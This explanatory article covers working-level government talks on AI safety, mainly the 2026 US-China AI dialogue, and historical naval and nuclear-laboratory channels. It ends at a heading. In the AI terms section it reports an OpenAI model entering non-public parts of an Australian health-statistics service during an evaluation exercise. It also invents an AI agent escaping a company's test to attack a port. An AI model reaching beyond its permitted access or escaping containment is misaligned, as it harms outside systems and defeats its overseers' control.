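# Working-level technical talks between governments on AI safety

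## What a working-level channel is and how to judge one

Working-level technical talks are regular meetings on one defined subject between two governments' experts and officials, held below the rank of minister. Rival governments have used them since the Cold War to deal with warships that steer too close to each other and with nuclear materials, and later with computer intrusions and terrorism. In AI safety, the talks cover accidents with AI systems and their misuse, and the most important pair of governments is the United States and China. The matter is pressing because the two agreed in September 2026 to start an AI dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, which events would count or what should follow an alert, according to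 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Who sits in the room

Few people outside the ministries know the participants' names. Much of the work is done by desk officers, the foreign-ministry or defence-ministry officials who follow one country or one file, draft the agenda and remember what the other side promised last time. Technical agencies, such as a cybersecurity centre or a standards body, also send staff. Military officers attend when the subject is ships, aircraft or weapons, and scientists from government laboratories attend when someone has to judge whether a claim is technically sound. AI fits this pattern less well because private companies build the leading systems, so a government delegation has to borrow their expertise or rely on what its own testers have found.

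The people in a working-level channel cannot bind a government on the spot. They work to a mandate, meaning instructions from superiors on what they may discuss, offer and hand over, and they take anything new back to the capital. A famous name at the top of a delegation can make a channel look more senior than it is. The 2026 AI dialogue is headed by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The working level is the two teams beneath them, who have been settling the agenda, participants and topics between meetings, partly online.

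At a summit, by contrast, leaders can agree on a principle quickly and leave its meaning for later. In November 2026, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. No written statement from the talks contained the principle, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Turning such a principle into rules an officer could follow is normally the job of working-level talks.

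A working-level channel usually produces confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as a notification or a visit, that lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces or technology. The channel has no final text to reach, whereas treaty negotiators have authority to agree on a binding text and finish their job when the leaders sign it.

### The tracks of diplomacy

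Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments, and they include working-level channels. Track two talks involve only private experts, such as academics and think-tank staff. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, describes track 1.5 talks as a mix of private experts and officials, with the officials attending in an unofficial capacity.

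NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, cites the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example of track 1.5. Two American research institutes ran it in turn from 2004 to 2019, and serving officers and officials attended. At a more recent track 1.5 dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, about 40 officials, scholars and business figures discussed topics including trade and AI, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026).

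These labels are loosely defined. The book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* says at the outset that its subject "defies easy definition", and USIP's *Peacemaker's Toolkit* notes that practitioners and scholars use competing definitions. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than their American counterparts, so the same meeting can be track two for the Americans and closer to track 1.5 for the Chinese. A participant's employer is a less useful test than whether they speak under instructions, for a government that will answer for what they say. The setting hardly matters. According to NTI, US and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 during a hike near Lake Geneva.

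Private talks can help official ones. Military talks between the United States and China stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In KPBS's public-radio report *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time, described how the talks were revived. US officials floated ideas in private "track two" meetings about the level and topics at which talks might resume, then took the results into formal channels and negotiated there. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in such meetings, told the same reporter that they can gain time and prepare for official talks but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Private experts also cannot answer an emergency call on behalf of a navy.

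### Four terms from AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, so officials who write the term into an agreement need a way to update its definition. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in spring 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Anthropic withheld it from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it.

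An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window for giving a computer orders). An agent can act directly on a computer in another country, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless a person follows it. Something close to this has already happened between friendly states. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

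*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Testers might check whether the model can break into a well-defended network, or whether it ignores an order to stop. The Australian episode shows that testing carries its own risks, since a poorly contained model can reach systems outside the test environment.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Nobody can recall it after publication, and users can train away its refusals. This matters for talks that aim to keep dangerous tools from non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal gangs or individuals acting without a government's orders). Two governments can agree on how to guard a model that sits on a company's servers, but once a model is published they can only discuss how to limit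 the damage.

### What a channel can do

A channel can agree definitions, exchange information, notify incidents and review incidents afterwards. The examples below are invented.

**Agreeing definitions** can show two governments where they disagree. The United States and China have not settled on a name for their 2026 AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the name used in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In a hypothetical meeting, two delegations might spend a morning on the phrase "loss of control". The visitors mean a system that copies itself onto computers its owner does not run, while the hosts mean any system that an operator fails to shut down within ten minutes. By evening they have marked yes or no beside each of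 eight situations and found that they disagree about two. Guest and colleagues suggested that experts from both countries write shared glossaries of AI safety terms, partly because writing them would be practice in cooperation.

**Exchanging information** can be quite narrow. Country A's testing agency might explain how it checks whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, including how many questions it asks, who grades the answers, and how a comparison group does with an ordinary search engine. It would not share the questions or the scores. Country B's agency might then notice that its own test has no comparison group and add one. Bessent expects a similar exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

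Useful information shared in these talks is rarely useful only for safety. Guest and colleagues warned that experts in such meetings could spread know-how about building more powerful systems, and that institutions might not send their experts for fear of this. They proposed rules against sharing technical specifics. Learning about a rival is also a reason to attend. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials believe AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably reason the same way about the United States, and each side will then withhold whatever it thinks the other came to learn.

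**Notifying incidents** means telling the other government of a dangerous event, in an agreed form, with what is known of its cause. The message goes between contact points, the named offices that must receive and answer it. For example, a port's computers might come under attack at night from addresses in a rival country, where an AI agent has escaped from a company's test. The rival's contact point sends the times and addresses, and says that the company has cut the agent's access, no government body ordered the attack, the cause is unknown, and the next message will follow in four hours. The port's government may not believe any of this. Attribution, establishing who carried out an intrusion and on whose orders, is slow, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. But the defenders can check its specific claims against their own records before anyone orders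 a response. Christopher LaRoche, in an argument that EconoTimes summarised, worried that if two countries share no criteria for notification, one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack.

**Reviewing incidents** happens months later, when people are calmer. In the invented port case, technicians from both countries compare logs and find that the warning went out nine hours late because the duty officer wanted to confirm the cause first. They change the form so that a first message doesn't have to state a cause. They also find that the addresses in the message matched those in the port's logs, which gives the defenders some reason to trust the next message. Without such a review, the sender of a false notification would face few consequences.

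### Five questions for any channel

A channel on naval accidents and one on cyber intrusions have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to both.

1. *Who took part, and on whose mandate?* A captain whose admiral can change the sailing orders may be worth more than an ambassador who has to ask three other ministries.
2. *What did they exchange?* Telephone numbers, test methods and dated records count for more than views.
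3. *What measurably changed?* This could be a written procedure, the time between an event and a warning, or the number of dangerous encounters.
4. *What happened in a crisis?* Somebody either used the channel or did not, and somebody at the other end either answered or did not.
5. *How did the channel end, or why did it survive?* Governments often practise linkage, which means making attendance or progress in one set of talks depend on concessions or behaviour in another field. The military talks that stopped after Pelosi's visit did not stop over anything the officers had said to each other.

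Readers can rarely answer the second question from official summaries. The first US–China working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November 2026. According to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, the Chinese commerce ministry described the exchanges as frank, deep and constructive, and the two sides announced no specific agreement and no date for another meeting. Global Times used nearly the same three adjectives for the track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026 and for the round before it in 2024. Since these adjectives are used both for talks about farm produce and for talks about the whole relationship, readers can't learn anything about either from them.

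Answering the third question fairly means judging a channel against its mandate. If a channel was set up to exchange telephone numbers, a continuing arms race does not mean it failed. USIP advises that unofficial dialogues have clear, achievable objectives, and this advice applies well enough to official talks.

### Why success is hard to prove

If dangerous encounters fall from ten a year to four after a channel opens, either the talks or improving relations may have caused the drop. Governments often open channels when relations are already improving, and better relations make commanders more careful whether or not officials meet. For example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume US–China military talks at their 2023 summit in California, so a comparison of the months before and after the talks resumed would include the effects of the summit too.

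Judgments of channels that open after a scare are subject to a different bias. An exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, and observers then credit the new talks with the improvement. Avoided accidents also leave no record. For example, a ship's captain who turns away in good time because he has read the agreed rules has no collision to report.

Testimony from participants is limited evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in track two talks on military AI, told KPBS that the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, under which humans and not AI control any decision to use nuclear weapons, "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at track two. He may be right, but he is judging a dialogue he took part in, and two leaders who did not want AI controlling their nuclear weapons might have reached the same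 understanding without it. Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence because it describes steps that others could check. In her account, officials tried particular ideas in private meetings and carried them into a negotiation that she knew from the inside, though even she cannot know what would have happened without those meetings.

Confidentiality makes this worse. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to keep secret who said what, since people then speak more freely, but this also keeps the evidence from everyone else. General research on dialogue does not fill the gap either. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the evidence on whether dialogues work, focuses on peacebuilding dialogue between social groups, which is very different from talks between two navies or two testing agencies.

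A channel that people used while relations were getting worse is stronger evidence that such channels work than one that did well while relations were improving, because the general state of relations was working against it. Comparing two channels between the same governments in the same years is also useful. The state of relations is roughly the same for both, so any difference in how they fared must have some other cause, such as the mandate or the subject. Small traceable effects, like a changed form or a time-stamped warning, are more convincing than a general claim that a channel kept the peace. Failure is much easier to establish than success, because the date and number of an unanswered call can be checked.

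## Navy-to-navy talks on incidents at sea, from 1972 and from 1998

The United States has held regular talks with two rivals about dangerous encounters at sea. It has met with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, under a 1972 agreement, and with China under a 1998 agreement. Military officers do most of the talking in both, and both aim to keep a collision from growing into a fight. The Soviet talks continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting-down of a Korean airliner, but China has broken off its talks in response to a politician's visit to Taiwan.

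### The agreement of 1972

American and Soviet crews often interfered with each other at sea during the 1960s. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) lists aircraft that flew low and close, ships that deliberately bumped other ships, and mock attacks on American vessels. According to an account by the Federation of American Scientists, both sides made threatening movements. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from flight operations on the carrier Hornet. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another carrier, USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew.

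Washington had proposed talks earlier that spring, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons for the change. Both sides had come to fear that an incident could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. Soviet spy ships and aircraft now did much the same work as American ones, so both fleets had something to protect. Relations were also improving. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most. In 1970 the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 ships, and a Soviet interpreter later said in private that his admirals doubted whether some of their young captains could handle a ship safely near the Americans.

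Naval staffs negotiated the text in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention. Politicians also gave the negotiators a deadline. The first session, in Moscow in October 1971, took place in the week the two governments announced that Richard Nixon would visit the Soviet Union, and the second ended days before his trip. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement during the summit, on 25 May 1972.

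The hardest question was how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Soviets wanted fixed limits, and the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. The Soviets dropped this demand on the promise that the two sides could return to the subject, as Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, an admiral, was still complaining that the agreement set no distances.

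The main rules are short enough for a captain to remember:

- Ships near each other stay well clear, and do not manoeuvre in a way that hinders the other side's formation or a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- A ship on surveillance may follow another, but it must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines a light on its navigation bridge.
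- Pilots approach ships and aircraft with caution. They do not fly aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.
- Each side gives mariners and pilots advance notice of dangerous activity on the high seas.

These rules allow ships to spy on each other, and limit only how close they come and how aggressively they behave. The agreement applies outside the territorial sea, the belt of water along a coast that belongs to the coastal state, and covers submarines only when they are on the surface. A 1973 protocol extended protection from harassment to merchant ships.

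In 1974 the two navies added their own table of signals to the international code. With these signals, captains who share no language can tell each other what they are about to do instead of guessing from each other's heading. The table appears in the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet. "RT9 - 6", sent by flag, lamp or radio, means that the sender will cross behind the other ship at a distance of 600 metres. "RU2 - 5" means that the sender will begin a turn to port in about five minutes. The other captain replies ZL1 if he has understood and ZL3 if he has not. Captains can also use a signal to propose a practice session.

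### From an encounter to the yearly review

The same instruction lays out what happens on the American side after a suspected violation:

1. The ship or aircraft promptly reports by message, with positions, courses, speeds and any signals exchanged.
2. Navy headquarters can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché, the naval officer at the embassy in Washington. The instruction forbids staff to call this a diplomatic protest. If a protest is appropriate, diplomats make it separately.
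3. Within 15 working days the unit sends a full written report with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, video. Close-up pictures taken for intelligence are of limited value, because they don't show how the two ships were moving in relation to each other.
4. When the Russians allege an American violation, the American units involved have to report too, and their fleet commander evaluates what happened.
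5. Delegations from the two navies discuss the cases in detail at the yearly review, and the fleets keep their records until they have its results.

The complaint thus reaches the other navy quickly, and the two sides do not argue over blame until both have evidence. The navy does not normally classify the details of an incident, so its officers can share their evidence with the other side. These steps come from a 2008 instruction, and early practice may have been looser, but the attaché was already receiving complaints by 1980.

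The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation not to posture, to take no interest in secrets, and to "admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right" (quoted in Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). The meeting produced the protocol on merchant ships.

Ten years later the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans saw a pattern in Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next review and the practice stopped. He said the Soviets also objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedure. Lehman had good reason to praise his own service's channel, but he included a concession by his own side, which officials who only want to claim a success tend to leave out.

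### The count of incidents

The best-known figure is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes it from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, but doesn't say who counted the incidents or how they were defined. A review of Winkler's later book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions his list of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have passed 300 in under eight years, so either the number kept falling steeply or the two counts measure different things.

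The agreement may not fully explain the fall in incidents after 1972, which also coincided with warmer relations. Redden and Saunders report that maritime incidents dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, when there was no agreement, and rose again in 1970. They think American expressions of concern were one cause of the earlier drop.

The October 1973 war in the Middle East is a more informative case because American-Soviet relations were tense. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo writes that the two navies had no serious incident and partly credits the 1972 agreement.

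### The reviews in bad years

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In spring 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and complained to the naval attaché, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Two more incidents followed that month. The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

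Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review. Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to the Pentagon's office for international security affairs, recommending that it approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. That office had itself been considering postponing the review or moving it to Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a delay because the Soviets could claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the Americans now had some to raise. His view prevailed, and the delegation flew to Moscow on time.

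After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back the entertainment around the talks, which did not compromise safety. They declined lavish outings beyond Moscow, and their Soviet hosts, rather hurt, kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but those who visited in 1981 saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 the US defence secretary forbade his delegation to spend a night outside Moscow. The talks stayed cordial despite these restrictions.

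On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States complained through the agreement's procedure. Foley, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and said they did. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets conciliatory at the 1984 review and open about what their ships had done. Both witnesses are American, but they describe a specific request and the change in behaviour that followed, during one of the worst months of the Cold War.

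The 1972 agreement did not apply when Soviet ships deliberately bumped the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron off Crimea in February 1988, because its rules do not cover territorial waters. The American ships had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters peacefully. The two governments had to settle the matter separately, and in 1989 they agreed on an interpretation of the law.

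In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union extended the naval model to their other forces. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, had suggested a similar forum for land and territorial waters two years earlier. A joint military working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, and the chiefs of the two militaries signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities that June.

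The record after the Cold War is patchier. Moss mentions breaks of several years in the reviews, though delegations met at Newport in 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy (2018), in Moscow in 2018. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Talks about the rules would not prevent such flights if the pilots had orders to intimidate the ship, because they would already know the rules.

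### The agreement of 1998

The US defence secretary, William Cohen, and his Chinese counterpart, General Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, has nine short articles, which provide for meetings but set no rules for captains or pilots. Delegations led by an admiral or general meet each year for two or three days to discuss agenda items both sides have accepted, such as search and rescue or how ships should communicate when they meet at sea. Expert working groups can study questions between annual meetings, and either side can ask for a special meeting.

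The details of the talks are confidential, and outsiders can see only an agreed summary. A government that cannot take part only has to send written notice. The delegations include foreign-ministry staff as well as naval officers.

The lack of rules was partly an American choice. Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who worked in the Pentagon's policy office during the negotiations, reports that the State and Defense Departments consistently rejected calls to copy the Soviet agreement. He agreed with them, arguing that a similar agreement would treat the Chinese navy as the equal of the American one and help it win a bigger budget at home. He also argued that it would bind only the two militaries, while most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from China's fisheries and oceanographic agencies. The argument about prestige is now dated, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when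 he wrote. The second argument is better, because the agreement would not have covered those agencies' ships.

The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans wanted procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

### The EP-3 collision and the rules of 2014

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected and was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The maritime channel had no part in ending the crisis, but the two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December. The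 channel was therefore of at least some use, since Redden and Saunders write that military contacts in general stopped for more than a year. The annual meeting in April 2002 was only the third since the agreement, according to a release from the US Office of International Information Programs (2002).

None of these meetings addressed the underlying dispute over military activity in exclusive economic zones. Such a zone normally extends 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, and the country controls fishing and other resources within it. The EP-3 was flying in China's zone. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign forces may operate freely in these zones, including to spy. China regards American surveillance in its zone as illegal and hostile.

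In March 2009 five Chinese vessels interfered with an American surveillance ship, USNS Impeccable, in the same zone. One belonged to the navy, two belonged to civilian agencies, and two were cargo ships. The cargo ships stopped in front of the Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency stop. Such episodes were notorious but may not have been typical. Redden and Saunders noted in 2012 that Chinese pilots intercepted many American flights without incident, and that no one could tell from open sources whether close calls were becoming more frequent.

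The channel had no rules until 2014, when the two militaries adopted the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. Their delegations now review these rules every year. That year, 21 navies, including the American and Chinese, approved a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The sessions had also begun to resemble the reviews with the Soviets. U.S. Pacific Command reported that officers at one session in Qingdao went through the previous year's unsafe incidents. On paper, these changes supplied most of what the 1998 agreement had lacked.

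### Suspension and return

Despite the better rules, China suspended the maritime talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, along with other military dialogues and talks on climate and law enforcement, including drug control. According to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 quarrel over a Chinese spy balloon. Austin used the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

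The Chinese side had the equipment and presumably somebody to pick up the receiver, but it lacked permission, or the wish, to talk. The Soviet government was also under heavy public attack when it received the complaint after the Korean airliner incident, and its navy answered.

American officials tried out terms for renewed talks at the track two meetings that Sarah Beran described to KPBS, and these meetings helped restore the channel. They were useful because "resuming military talks" could mean anything from a call between ministers to a meeting of colonels. Officials could also test ideas there without the public embarrassment of having a formal offer refused. The formal decision to resume came only at the Biden–Xi summit of 2023.

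The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024. Its previous meeting was about 28 months earlier, in December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). Ian Francis, an army colonel, led the American side. VOV World quoted him as calling the agreement his command's "primary means" of discussing air and maritime safety directly with the Chinese military.

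The two sides have since met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* report. They kept to this schedule in 2025, through months of trade tensions. At the November 2025 session in Hawaii, they discussed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. They met again in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, where they reviewed the 2014 rules and agreed on topics for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington the same month. The revived channel looks steady enough that Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China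 AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want to adapt its format for AI.

It is harder to say how much the meetings have changed what happens at sea. As reported in the press, the Chinese navy's statements on the 2025 and 2026 sessions list topics but don't give the number of unsafe encounters or mention any procedure that either side changed. They do include complaints, such as the navy's restatement after the May 2026 meeting of China's opposition to "close-in reconnaissance" (Global Times, *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety*, 2026). In 1983 Lehman could point to a practice that each side had dropped, but these statements contain no comparable claim.

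### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the Soviet and American navies were in similar positions. Soviet spy ships worked off both American coasts, where the US Navy could have harassed them in return, so restraint protected both fleets. In 2012, China had few similar operations to protect. Redden and Saunders concluded that China gained less from tolerating surveillance than the United States did, and that its leaders, unlike the Soviets, thought the risk of escalation was small and manageable. They also expected some of this to change over 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy grew and operated farther from home.

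China suspended the talks ten years later, in August 2022, so its larger fleet had not protected the talks from political disputes. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a navy can grow a great deal without sending spy ships to California. But there is little evidence so far that Chinese naval growth alone will repair the channel.

A second difference is who controls the talks. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy prized the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Redden and Saunders argue that the Chinese navy has the opposite incentive, because standing up to American ships wins it public support and money. Chinese officials also repeatedly told their American counterparts that good political relations had to come before progress on difficult military questions. The 2022 suspension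 closely fits this doctrine.

Naval officers have not always pressed to keep the talks going. In 1980, admirals considered a delay, and a lawyer talked the Pentagon out of it. His argument worked because the 1972 agreement had rules that the Soviets could break and a yearly review at which to raise violations. He would have had a weaker case under the 1998 agreement, which has no operating rules and lets either side skip a meeting by sending a letter. But the stronger text of the 1972 agreement did not prevent the reviews with Russia from later lapsing for years.

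The dispute over lawful presence best explains the dangerous encounters themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their warships to move freely on the high seas, so most of their incidents were by-products of two fleets operating close together. Redden and Saunders argue that Chinese harassment, by contrast, is deliberate and meant to make surveillance risky enough that the Americans reconsider it. An effective safety rule would defeat that purpose. They quote a Chinese officer who told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security.

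Two comparisons support them, because in each, the same navies behaved differently in different waters. The Soviet navy mostly kept to the rules on the high seas, but in 1988 it rammed American ships in a part of the Black Sea where it disputed their right to be. The Chinese navy, whose government objects to American ships off its coast, worked with them professionally against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. The Chinese comparison is weaker because pirates are a common enemy and China could handpick the captains it sent so far from home. The Soviet comparison has fewer such complications, and the Black Sea dispute ended when the two governments agreed on the law.

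Beijing stopped the meetings in August 2022 over Taiwan, however, not over the legal dispute. No ship or aircraft had done anything new in China's economic zone that month to prompt the decision, and Beijing could have made it even if the two navies had agreed completely on the law of the sea.

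## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

The US Navy could discuss incidents with the Soviet navy partly because it did not normally classify the details. Nuclear weapons laboratories have far more to hide. Even so, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the locks on American warheads, scientists from both countries measured each other's bomb tests in 1988, and American laboratories later helped Russia guard its plutonium. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories progressed to a week-long demonstration of safeguards equipment in Beijing in 1998, but collapsed the following year after a congressional committee concluded that China had stolen warhead designs.

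### Letting Moscow learn about warhead locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The earliest PALs did little more than lock the weapon's control and firing systems. Some later versions wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, if someone tampers with it.

The United States first wanted these locks because it was distributing nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe in the early 1960s, and officials feared that an ally might seize one or that a deranged person might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the deliveries until plans to install locks were under way. Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum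 No. 160* (June 1962).

An unlocked Soviet warhead was a danger to Americans too, so the administration chose to let Moscow learn of the idea of locking warheads. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the purpose and general principle of the locks in a public speech, without giving away any hardware.

It is hard to tell how much the disclosure changed, because the Soviet leadership closely watched its own officers and had reason to lock its warheads whatever the United States did. But telling the Soviets did the United States little harm, since the idea of a lock doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

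### The joint tests of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to check a test's yield.

Seismologists can estimate the yield of an underground nuclear explosion from the strength of the seismic waves recorded at stations in other countries. But the same bomb shakes the ground more in one kind of rock than in another, so the estimate depends on knowing the rock at the test site. Some specialists thought seismic estimates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 once calibrated for the Soviet site. The Reagan administration considered the existing estimates too imprecise, and from 1983 it pressed for measurements at the site itself.

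The method it preferred, called CORRTEX, works like this:

1. Technicians drill a hole near the bomb's shaft and lower a long electrical cable into it.
2. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes.
3. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes more and more of the cable. The intact part gets shorter, so the echoes come back sooner.
4. Analysts use the echoes to work out how fast the shock wave travelled. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same rock, which gives them the yield.

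The host government has to let foreign technicians install equipment close to a live nuclear device, which governments are reluctant to do because the equipment might pick up more than the yield.

In 1987, senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats with this problem, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two sides decided to test their methods on real explosions. Their leaders approved the plan at a summit in Washington that December, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement in 1988.

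On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada. Both sides planned to measure the yield and then discuss the results, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). On 14 September, the two sides did the same with a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Because the hosts also took measurements, each visiting delegation could compare its figure with one from people familiar with the bomb.

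The experiment served both sides of the technical argument by testing the cable method and giving seismologists explosions of known size to calibrate their estimates. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic waves alone, with calibration curves from before the test, to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of 1.3, the true yield would be between about 87 and 147 kilotons, just inside the treaty limit.

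The White House drew a different lesson, saying in a statement also held by the Reagan Library that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. It published the statement on the day of the second explosion, before anyone could have analysed the data properly, so the statement is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what the scientists had found.

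The 1990 protocol combined the approaches, providing for cable measurements at the test site, seismic recordings from stations inside the testing country, and on-site inspections. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990.

Few technical exchanges have had such a clear effect on a treaty. Better relations helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev was already in power and the leaders had approved the experiment at a summit. But the negotiators still needed the experiment to learn whether the cables worked and what the other side's technicians would do at a test site. The new procedures were used only briefly, because both countries had stopped testing by the mid-1990s.

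### Securing Russian nuclear material

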